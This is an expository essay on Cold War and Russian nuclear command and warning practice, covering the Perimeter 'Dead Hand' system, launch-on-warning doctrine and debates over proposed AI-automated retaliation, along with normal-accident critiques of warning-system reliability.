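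A commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, studied the question for more than a year and recommended riding out an attack before retaliating. The Defence Council, which set military policy, agreed in July 1969. The military accepted the decision reluctantly, and Hines reports that Grechko delayed the work on the silos.

The decision also gave the Soviet Union a reason to put several warheads on each missile. If only 10 of 200 heavy missiles survived an attack, they could deliver 10 warheads if each carried one, or 100 if each carried ten. Many American analysts thought these missiles were meant to destroy the Minuteman silos in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) argues from test results in Kataev's papers that the missiles were too inaccurate for that. It also estimates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs could have survived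 an American first strike in 1979, even though about 40 percent of the silos were still weak.

Sources disagree about how seriously anyone considered launch on warning. In 2021 the Russian Nuclear Forces Project said that the participants did not consider it at all, whereas Podvig wrote in 2025 that planners considered it and rejected it. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, quote testimony that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin "very categorically prohibited" even discussing the idea. This suggests that somebody had raised it and may explain why the two accounts differ.

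### From an alarm to a launch order

To retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, the Soviet Union needed a command system that could still deliver orders. A team from the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute won the competition to design one. Among other things, the team studied how the number of people who had to agree would affect the system's reliability. Khromov told Podvig that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could confirm that they had met this target.

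Podvig pieces together the following procedure, partly from Yarynich's book:

1. The General Staff's duty officer validates an alarm from the warning system and contacts the country's leaders.
2. The leaders confer over Kavkaz, a secure communications network. The call probably has to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they use their Cheget terminals, the so-called nuclear suitcases, to send the preliminary command.
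4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, which it expects to come from sensors that detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders can then send the launch order, or decide not to respond.

The preliminary command is the most important safeguard in this sequence. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, and the command changes that by opening the channels that would transmit one. Since the command does not launch anything, leaders could send it on weaker evidence than they would need to start a war. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, even a General Secretary who wanted to launch at once could not skip this step. Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone, but he has no reliable information about exactly who had to take part.

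Waiting for explosions protected against errors that dual phenomenology could miss, because a faulty computer or a training tape might make every screen show a convincing attack but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Even a real explosion did not oblige the leaders to retaliate. Khromov thought they might have treated a single missile, or a single detonation, as an accident.

### What the warning was for

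Although an alarm could not justify a launch, the Soviet Union spent heavily on radars and satellites because its leaders needed to act before the first warheads arrived and possibly killed them. An alarm gave them time to hold the conference and send the preliminary command while they were still in contact with their forces.

The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. It could then send its orders through several channels, including the rockets of the Perimeter system. Leaders who feared a decapitating strike therefore had less reason to launch in a hurry, since killing them would not necessarily prevent retaliation.

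This procedure suited a country whose radars could confirm an ICBM attack only about ten minutes before the warheads landed. In those minutes, the leaders had to decide only whether to make a launch possible, not whether to start a nuclear war, as launch on warning would have required. A false alarm would have left the missiles in their silos, but it could still have done harm because the preliminary command removed a physical barrier and gave other people conditional authority to launch.

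### Launching while the attack was still arriving

By the early 1980s, more accurate American missiles had made it less likely that enough Soviet missiles would survive a full attack. The Soviet Union began moving towards launch from under attack, in which leaders would still wait for the first explosions but would launch before the attack ended. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project argues that because even a well-coordinated attack cannot hit every silo at once, this could save some missiles, though probably not many.

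How many it would save depends on how long the attack lasts. If warheads arrive at the silos evenly over *T* minutes, and the defender needs *d* minutes after the first explosion to confirm it, send the order and launch, then:

share of missiles that escape = 1 − *d*/*T*

With invented figures of four minutes for *d* and ten for *T*, 60 percent of the missiles escape. None do if the attacker can complete the whole strike in four minutes. Soviet equipment was fast enough to make the idea plausible. A rocket forces general told Hines that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and that by the mid-1970s missiles could launch about a minute after receiving it. Confirming the explosions and getting a decision from the leaders would probably have taken longer.

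The missiles also had to survive nearby explosions. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union exposed missile parts to radiation in a series of nuclear tests, which showed that the electronics were the weak point. Podvig reports that engineers had to redesign the guidance systems with hardened components that performed worse and broke down more often. According to Khromov, the hardening programme, and the electronics in particular, cost about as much as building the hardened silos in the early 1970s. The new R-36M2 missile also had a black coating, apparently to help it fly through a mushroom cloud. It entered service only in 1988, so for most of the 1980s launch from under attack relied largely on missiles that were not fully hardened for it.

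### One term with two meanings

Many Western writers have nonetheless described the Soviet Union as planning to launch on warning. *Strategic Command and Control*, by the Federation of American Scientists, states that the Soviet command system was "built on the principle of launch-on-warning". It adds that the General Staff could launch missiles with or without the political leaders' permission, which contradicts Podvig's account of the preliminary command.

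Part of the disagreement comes from the Russian terms. *Udar* means "strike", *otvetnyy* means "answering" and *vstrechnyy* means "meeting", as when two forces meet head-on. Khromov and the officers whom Hines interviewed used the compound of the two adjectives differently:

| Russian term | Khromov's meaning | Meaning in Hines's interviews |
|---|---|---|
| *Otvetnyy udar* | Retaliation after ride-out | The same |
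| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | Launch from under attack, ordered after the first explosions | Launch as soon as sensors detect American missiles, so that the two sides' missiles pass in flight |
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Launch on warning, before any explosion | Not listed as a separate option |

Podvig once used the terms in a way Khromov thought was wrong. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, from the book he edited in 2001, describes the main Soviet option as a "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike". Khromov wrote his notes in a copy of the Russian edition to correct this. Podvig accepted the correction and conceded that American debates had influenced the book's vocabulary.

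Soviet secrecy made the confusion worse. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) points out that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia explicitly declared a strategy of retaliating only after an attack. According to Podvig, Moscow did not try to explain its procedure to Washington. American officials were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

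### Weighing the witnesses

Translation cannot explain everything Hines heard. Several witnesses who had worked on war plans or nuclear command told him that launching before American warheads arrived was the preferred option from the mid-1970s. Lectures at the Soviet General Staff's academy from 1973 to 1975 seem to support them. In Hines's reading, the lecturers wanted Soviet missiles to launch before the American ones hit, and expected the High Command to hear of an attack within three to four minutes. The lectures are valuable evidence because they date from the period, whereas Khromov's notes and Hines's interviews depend on memory.

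The officers also had a good reason to want an early launch. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired a technical committee of the rocket forces, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' own institute estimated 10 percent. For a force of 1,400 ICBMs, that would mean 28 or 140 missiles, far fewer than Podvig's estimate of 300 survivors in 1979. The estimates may not conflict, because a missile can survive in its silo but never receive a launch order. Kalashnikov blamed poor communications, including reliance on a single military cable between Moscow and the Far East.

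Podvig can answer that most Soviet missiles did not need to survive an attack. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive, and thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. That might have been enough for a government that cared mainly about deterrence. But Viktor Surikov, a senior missile specialist, told Hines that the General Staff never really accepted pure retaliation.

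Hines's account is weakest on what the warning system could do. The satellites could not observe the American missile bases until 1981, and Votintsev refused to accept the over-the-horizon radars, yet Hines writes that both helped to make launch on warning possible by the mid-1970s. In a separate chronology, he notes that launch on warning was not put into practice until the late 1970s at the earliest, partly because the necessary warning systems were missing. The academy's lecturers were therefore probably describing what they hoped to do.

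Political leaders might have decided too slowly in any case. In a 1972 exercise, officers told General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million Soviet citizens, and asked him to press a button to retaliate. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, remembered that Brezhnev turned pale, trembled and asked Grechko several times whether it was definitely an exercise.

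Podvig's account fits the equipment better, because the late radar warning, the preliminary command and the expensive hardening all make sense for leaders who meant to wait. Still, the hardening does not prove that they had ruled out an earlier launch, since leaders who hoped to launch on warning would also want missiles that could survive if the order came late. Khromov was an official in the arms industry and may have known less about war plans than the General Staff officers did. Most likely, some of those officers wanted to launch before impact, while the command system allowed political leaders to wait.

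But the system did not force Soviet leaders to wait for a nuclear explosion. Podvig acknowledges that they could technically have sent the preliminary command and then ordered a true launch on warning, but he argues that this would have been extremely risky and that they had little need to do it. The evidence that no Soviet leader would have turned an alarm into a launch is therefore weaker than the strong evidence that no Soviet machine could.

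### The Russian doctrines of 2020 and 2024

Russia has since moved closer to launch on warning in its public statements, and perhaps in practice. In 2015 Dvorkin called on the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning and stop holding exercises for it. In 2019 the Russian Nuclear Forces Project wrote that a scenario President Putin had described, in which the attackers "will simply perish", looked like launch on warning, but it cautioned against taking his words too literally.

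War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* describes an earlier published doctrine that allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or if conventional aggression threatened the existence of the state. The June 2020 doctrine added "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies as grounds for nuclear use, so its wording no longer required Russia to wait for an explosion. In November 2024 the government extended the grounds to reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off)" of air and space weapons, so a large attack by aircraft could also qualify.

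Both doctrines permit a nuclear response without requiring one, and neither explains what would make the data reliable. Podvig accepts that they clearly allow launch on warning, but he suspects the government may mainly want to make an attacker less certain of the outcome, much as American officials did in the 1970s. He also thinks the basic command procedure has probably stayed the same, because geography still makes radar confirmation come so late, even with better satellites.

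## Perimeter and the case for retaliation that survives the leaders

If a country waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, the first explosions might kill the leaders who were supposed to give the order. To deal with this, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, the reserve system that could send launch orders by rocket. Many writers call it the Dead Hand, but that name fits only a fully automatic version, in which no person would decide whether to launch.

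Valery Yarynich, a colonel who spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, helped build Perimeter. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), he and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, described it as a way to restrain Soviet leaders. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Leaders who received a doubtful alarm could switch the system on and wait. It would stand down if the alarm was false and no explosions followed, but if the attack was real, the country would still retaliate, even if everyone in the Kremlin was dead.

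A little arithmetic shows why this might work. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the cost of launching if it is not, *V* the value that leaders place on being able to retaliate, and *s* the chance that the country could still retaliate if they waited. Waiting through a real attack then costs (1 − *s*) × *V* on average, so launching at once makes sense only when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *s*) × *V*)

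Suppose that nervous leaders fear losing the chance to retaliate as much as they fear starting a war by mistake, so *C* and *V* are equal. If *s* is 10 percent, they would launch once they thought an attack was more than 53 percent likely. If Perimeter raises *s* to 90 percent, they would wait until they were 91 percent sure. The figures are invented, and the alarm is no more reliable in the second case, but leaders who wait are much less likely to lose the chance to retaliate.

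The same guarantee could also discourage an enemy from attacking the leadership. David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Work on Perimeter had begun in 1974, so that fear cannot fully explain the project, but the Pershings probably made it more urgent.

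### From advance permission to launch

Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, gave one of the first public descriptions of the system. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed some of the details. His account, Yarynich's and Podvig's suggest the following sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff gives permission in advance. Podvig ties this to the preliminary command. Blair describes a message to a radio station, containing part of the codes that normally stop lower ranks from launching missiles.
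2. Sensors on the ground look for signs of a nuclear explosion, such as shaking, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the equipment checks whether any lines to the General Staff's war room still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because somebody with authority is presumably still alive.
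4. If the lines are dead, the authority to launch passes to a duty crew in a protected bunker.
5. If the crew decides to launch, command rockets leave their own hardened silos. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they pass over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order by radio.
6. The surviving missiles receive the order and launch without any action by their local crews.

This would help with the poor communications that Kalashnikov had complained about, but Perimeter could do nothing for missiles that the attack had destroyed.

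Bypassing the local crews saved time, but it meant the bunker crew would be the last people who could refuse to launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that draws heavily on Hoffman's book, reports that many officers in earlier exercises had tried to call headquarters to confirm a launch order. That habit would have slowed retaliation, but similar caution had kept most command posts from obeying the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s.

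### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union tested much of this sequence. Blair reports that the General Staff began the exercise by sending the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station then sent a launch order to an SS-20 rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 heavy ICBM in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

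American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary test. Smith (2009) describes the same launches in a blog post, *The Dead Hand*, and says the West soon forgot them. The tracking data confirm that the missiles flew, but what connected them is known only from Blair's interviews.

If Blair is right, the exercise showed that a rocket could carry a launch order to a distant missile. It was a much weaker test of the decision to launch, because there was no nuclear explosion for the sensors to detect and the General Staff was alive and running the exercise.

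Sources disagree about when Perimeter entered service. Thompson says it came online in 1985, and other accounts specify January of that year. Ryabikhin found the date 1986 on the Russian defence ministry's website. Vitalii Kataev, the Communist Party adviser, remembered it as operational by the early 1980s. These dates probably refer to different stages, as they did for the Oko satellites. Flight tests of the command rocket ran from 1979 to 1986, so Perimeter could have gone on duty in January 1985 and finished its trials the following year. Kataev may have been thinking of the earlier tests.

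### How automatic it was

The main accounts all leave people somewhere in the sequence, but they disagree about how much those people had to decide:

| Account | Main evidence | What people did after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | Interviews with Russian designers and operators, and with American officials | A small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures"; everything else was automatic |
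| Yarynich, interviewed by Thompson | His own work on the system | The bunker crew could launch or refuse |
| Hoffman, as reported by Beudot | Interviews, including with Yarynich | Three duty officers decided, once the conditions for a launch existed |
| Podvig | Communist Party papers and Yarynich's book | Somebody in the chain of command still had to assess the situation |

Yarynich contributed to at least three of these four accounts, so they are not independent. If he was wrong about the crew, or wanted to make his own work look safer, the same error might appear in several of them.

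Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically". Podvig thinks Blair confused a machine executing a launch order with a machine deciding to give one. Missiles could leave their silos without local crews, but this shows only that the Soviet Union had automated the execution of orders. By 2007 Blair was calling the system "semi-automatic".

The accounts of the former Soviet officials whom Hines interviewed are even harder to reconcile. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said the country had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically once leaders had activated it in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, the missile specialist, said engineers had designed such a system but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. General Danilevich also remembered the military rejecting the idea because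 it was too dangerous. Kataev said the system worked but was not completely automatic.

A Communist Party document from 1985 suggests that Perimeter was not fully automated. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for the military industry, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, quotes the passage. Belyakov would probably not have asked for such a system if Perimeter, which had just entered service, already was one.

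Podvig also concludes from the Soviet papers that the idea never had enough support among the leaders and that the command system never operated this way. This agrees with Yarynich, who told Thompson that the high command had turned down several fully automatic designs before 1985. But the memo is better evidence about 1985 than about later years, and Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve command post had.

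The tracking data show two launches, and the party papers show that at least one senior official wanted a Dead Hand and did not have one. The sensors, the waiting period, the bunker and its crew are known only from testimony. The idea that the crew would have made a real decision instead of following a checklist is an inference from what Yarynich said about them.

### A deterrent that nobody announced

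Perimeter could discourage an enemy from killing Soviet leaders only if the enemy knew about it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 satire *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but has not yet told anyone about it. The real Soviet Union did not tell the Americans about Perimeter either. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it. The Soviet military did not even tell Yuli Kvitsinsky, a leading Soviet arms negotiator.

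Thompson reports that Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared the United States would find a way to disable it. The larger reason, according to Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, was that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, so only they had to know about it. This explanation is reasonable, but half of the case for the system was that it would deter a decapitating strike. Secrecy prevented that, because an American planner who had never heard of Perimeter had as much reason to attempt such a strike as before.

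There is little evidence that Perimeter led leaders to wait. Neither man gave Thompson an example of a leader who had waited because of it. Thompson writes that it worked well as a restraint during the most dangerous days of the Cold War, but he dates the system to 1985, after the false alarm of September 1983 and Able Archer. Leaders in 1983 already followed the older practice of waiting for explosions, so some of the calming effect that Yarynich credited to Perimeter may have come from that practice.

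Yarynich later wanted the secrecy to end. He told Thompson that it was "nonsense not to talk about Perimeter", because publicity could help deter attacks in future crises.

### What the sensors and the crew could get wrong

Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut struck at once and made it look as if a war had begun. Yarynich replied that at least one human could still stop the launch.

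He could also have pointed out that requiring the sensors to detect several signs together should exclude most natural causes, much as dual phenomenology does for satellites and radars. An earthquake shakes the ground but does not release a burst of radiation, and a reactor accident does not produce the blast wave of a nuclear weapon.

A single real explosion would be harder to assess. One stray missile, or an accident with a Soviet warhead near Moscow, could correctly trigger every sensor and also cut the lines to the General Staff. Khromov thought Soviet leaders might have treated a single detonation as an accident, but with the lines cut, the bunker crew could not have asked them. Thompson's description suggests that one explosion could start the sequence, though the designers may have set a higher threshold.

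Yarynich called the crew a "last layer of sanity", according to Beudot, and thought they might see no point in retaliating when half the world was already destroyed. Hoffman worried that a well-drilled crew would simply launch. Thompson adds that the person on duty might be a government minister sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old junior officer. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, Yarynich said, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

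That uncertainty is a problem for the design. The crew must be almost certain to launch after a real attack, or the system will not deter one, but they must also refuse when the evidence is misleading, or they could start an accidental war. The two situations could look exactly alike from a sealed bunker with dead telephone lines.

Even so, the designers' argument may hold even if the crew is not especially sceptical. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaders without Perimeter would launch after one in 100 convincing false alarms. With Perimeter, they always switch it on and wait, but one time in 1,000 the sensors and the communications check both mislead the crew, who then launch nine times out of ten. The risk that a false alarm leads to a launch falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,100. If the crew always launched, the risk would be only 1 in 1,000, so almost all the improvement comes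 from waiting for an explosion.

The benefit shrinks if leaders switch the system on for minor alarms they would once have ignored. If they would have waited anyway, Perimeter makes retaliation more certain but adds a small risk of accidental war.

### American rockets that carried a human order

The United States built command rockets too. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System could use missiles carrying radio transmitters to broadcast a launch order if an attack had destroyed other communications, but somebody with authority had to give that order first. Thompson notes that the United States also had seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions, but never combined them with the rockets into a system like Perimeter because it feared an accident.

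The American counterpart, an airborne command post called Looking Glass, relied more on people than Perimeter did. From 1961 to 1990, the Air Force kept it in the air at all times, with a crew that could order missile launches if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. American officials told the Soviet Union about it so that it could work as a deterrent.

Blair thought the two countries were more alike than this suggests. He wrote that American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed in some form from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair called them the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". If Yarynich was right about the bunker crew, both countries had given people permission to launch after the leaders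 were dead. The Soviet crew relied more on equipment to learn that this had happened, and their order would bypass the local missile crews.

### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists proposed a system much closer to a true Dead Hand. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack, perhaps six minutes at most. They suggested that the president choose responses in advance and that an AI system then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct American forces to carry it out.

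They considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or put its own missiles close enough to its rivals to give them equally little time to respond. They admitted that AI had often failed, and that a program could not learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as one had learned the board game Go.

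Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their system would go well beyond Perimeter because it would assess the incoming attack itself. Yarynich wanted Perimeter to let leaders ignore a doubtful warning until nuclear weapons had exploded, which is what made it defensible. The American system could act on the warning alone, so a false alarm that Perimeter was supposed to make harmless could start a war.

They also claimed that Washington had learned of Perimeter and signalled to Moscow that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. They gave no evidence for this, and Shultz's statement makes it doubtful that top officials knew of the system in the 1980s.

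O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was not as new as claimed. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long distance, so it gives leaders more time, although it is harder to predict where it will land. Its Poseidon nuclear torpedo could hardly reach the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington were a real danger, but had been for decades.

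O'Brien objected to the machine itself because it would lack the complete information available in a game of Go, where every piece is visible. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and, once fighting began, destroy some of them. He did want computers to help analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a port known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the two until January 1963. Software might have made the connection in time. O'Brien preferred cheaper ways to protect the president's ability to give orders, such as mobile command posts and restoring Air Force One's ability to refuel in the air.

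The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that engineers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated attacks, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. He also thought that a country sure of its ability to strike back could tolerate a shorter warning, which is close to the argument for Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin answered that relying on a second strike means accepting a first one, which would kill many Americans and perhaps the president.

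Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), which proposed a system with two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and remind the president of the response chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

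This would catch some programming errors, but algorithms that all receive the same misleading data could agree and still be wrong. Calling in a person whenever the algorithms disagree would also bring back the delay the system was meant to remove. In a crisis, the president would switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, as Belyakov had suggested in 1985.

### What Russia has said since

Ryabikhin notes that General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, confirmed in a 2011 interview that Perimeter existed and was still on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that Perimeter was working and had been improved, but might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president, invoked the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel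 with President Trump. On 1 August, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

In September 2026, journalists from several countries reported that Russia had greatly expanded an underground command centre inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes their investigation. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, repeated their finding that large amounts of building material had gone to the site between 2018 and 2024, but added no official confirmation.

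Some headlines said that Russia had brought the Dead Hand back. Podvig (2026) replied in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that Russia had never switched the system off and that there was no evidence of a change in how its nuclear command works. He regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of having nuclear weapons.

Two Russian commentators who were not speaking for the government defended Perimeter the same week. Alexander Kazakov, a political philosopher, said in remarks carried by Vesti (2026), a state news service, that it runs around the clock. This may be consistent with Yarynich's description of a system that stays on standby until somebody activates it. Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel, told Vesti that Perimeter would set Russia's nuclear forces in motion if the enemy had struck and contact with the leadership was lost, but he did not mention a crew.

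## The view that human checks could not make the system safe

Some American critics thought that officials in Washington, Soviet planners and the designers of Perimeter expected too much of the people who were supposed to stop a false alarm before it led to a launch. The critics accepted that the officers were usually careful, but worried that such a large warning network would eventually fail in a way that nobody on duty could understand in the few minutes available.

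Much of their case came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve failed and the operators then made matters worse, but Perrow blamed the system. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote in *Normal Accidents*, as quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019). He called the accident "normal" because it followed from the plant's design, not because such accidents were common.

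Perrow expected the worst trouble in systems that combined *complex interaction* with *tight coupling*. Complex interaction means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot pause the process or improvise. A university is complex, but people there usually have time to correct a mistake. Engineers understand how a dam can fail, though it leaves them little slack.

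Missile warning had both complex interactions and tight coupling. Nobody had planned for the radar at Thule to detect the Moon, or for a training program to be reported to the Soviet General Staff as a Chinese attack. In June 1980 the messages that NORAD sent to test its telephone lines turned into false alarms, and Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had no display of what it was sending. The coupling was tight because missiles fly fast. One of these alarms set off preparations to launch an airborne command post in the Pacific, and the aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

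Perrow also noticed a conflict between tight coupling, which calls for staff to follow drills exactly, and complex interaction, which calls for them to be free to depart from the drills. Hart and Goldwater raised the same problem without using his theory when they asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario, and whether controllers had the training to balance a checklist against their own judgement. They also wondered whether controllers busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that came right after it. If they could not, a false alarm might cause a missed attack.

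### Sagan on backups and blame

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the history of American nuclear weapons, including false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis that had stayed almost unknown for decades. He concluded that backup systems, strict discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe.

He argues in part that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. The line-test messages are a good example, since NORAD sent them only to make sure a real warning would get through.

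Backups can also fail together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two warning channels gives a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. But if 1 percent of those alarms come from something the channels share, such as a computer or a training tape, both will do so about once in 90,000 days. Adding a third channel with the same shared weakness barely helps, because the shared cause would set off all three.

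The obvious remedy is to make the channels different, and to some extent the United States had done so. A 1986 GAO report, as summarised by the IT Law Wiki, found that NORAD and the three other main command centres did not process or display warning data identically. The drawback was that their displays might conflict during a real attack, and officers would have to spend some of their few minutes deciding which to trust.

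Sagan also complained that defence officials failed to learn from the false alarms. According to the National Security Archive's summary, they blamed a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, and so avoided asking whether they had designed the command system badly. Blaming the tape was especially convenient, since NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure of 1979. Sagan thought officials had convinced themselves that the system was "foolproof". He argued that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

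### Borning's argument from software

Borning agreed with most reviewers that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. But he opposed any policy that assumed the computers would work without failure.

He thought the hardest problem was the specification, the written description of what a program should do in every situation. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification, but the proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Such a proof would not have prevented the Moon alarm at Thule, because nobody had written the Moon into the specification.

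Testing has a similar weakness, since designers test for the situations they have imagined. Routine use exposes some that they haven't, as it did at Thule within days. But a warning system matters most when both countries are on high alert, and nobody could test it properly under those conditions without many real nuclear crises. Rare faults would be hard to find even in calm conditions. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 years, engineers would need to watch it run without failure for about 3,000 years.

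Repairs add their own risk. Borning quotes an estimate that a software fix has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new error, and warning software needed constant changes as the weapons changed. He also collected failures in systems whose designers had taken reliability seriously:

| System | What went wrong | What should have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry nuclear plant, 1975 | A fire in one cable tray disabled many safety systems | The safety systems were backups for one another |
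| ARPANET, an American computer network, 1980 | An unusual hardware fault made one process consume the resources the network needed, and the whole network collapsed | The software was meant to stop a single fault from spreading |
| First space shuttle launch, 1981 | A fix for an earlier fault left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start out of step | Four computers ran the same software, and a fifth ran a different system |

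In the shuttle's case the backups caused the problem, because a single computer cannot fall out of step with itself.

These examples show that careful engineers can miss unusual combinations of faults, but not how often, since Borning chose cases where systems had failed. They also leave out the officers who would look at a warning before anyone acted on it. Borning answered that people would have less and less time to look. The military was developing "data fusion", in which computers merge reports from many sensors into a single picture. A computer usually gives no sign that a situation is beyond what it can handle.

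### Two alert systems that could set each other off

Borning also argued that the American and Soviet forces formed a single system, because each side watched the other. If Soviet officers read an American alert as preparation for an attack and raised their own readiness, their response would seem to confirm the false alarm that had caused the alert. He compared the danger to the mobilisations of 1914, when each European army's precautions gave the others a reason to mobilise.

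Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that each country raises its readiness by a fraction *k* of any rise it sees in the other. If a false alarm raises one country's readiness by one unit, that country ends up at:

total rise = 1 / (1 − *k*²)

With *k* at 0.5, the total is 1.33 units and the scare dies away. At 0.9 it is more than 5 units, and at 1 or above it never settles. Real commanders do not follow a formula, but this is close to what Borning meant when he said the two forces become more tightly coupled in a crisis. Officers assume in calm times that the other side is holding an exercise, but they are less willing to assume this when they expect war.

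His most vivid case comes from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that this might set off NATO's war plan, which then meant a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

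The 1956 story illustrates coincidence better than it illustrates automation, because people did most of the misreading and other people worked out the truth in time. It does show that separate errors can look like independent confirmation, which is a problem for anyone who relies on comparing several sources.

There is little evidence of an actual spiral. Pentagon officials said that Soviet readiness did not noticeably rise after the alarm of 3 June 1980. During Able Archer in 1983, Soviet forces reacted to a NATO exercise, but the American officers in charge did not raise the readiness of their own forces in response. Both cases suggest that *k* was low, at least on one side. But no rule required the American officers to hold back, and neither episode took place during an open confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis.

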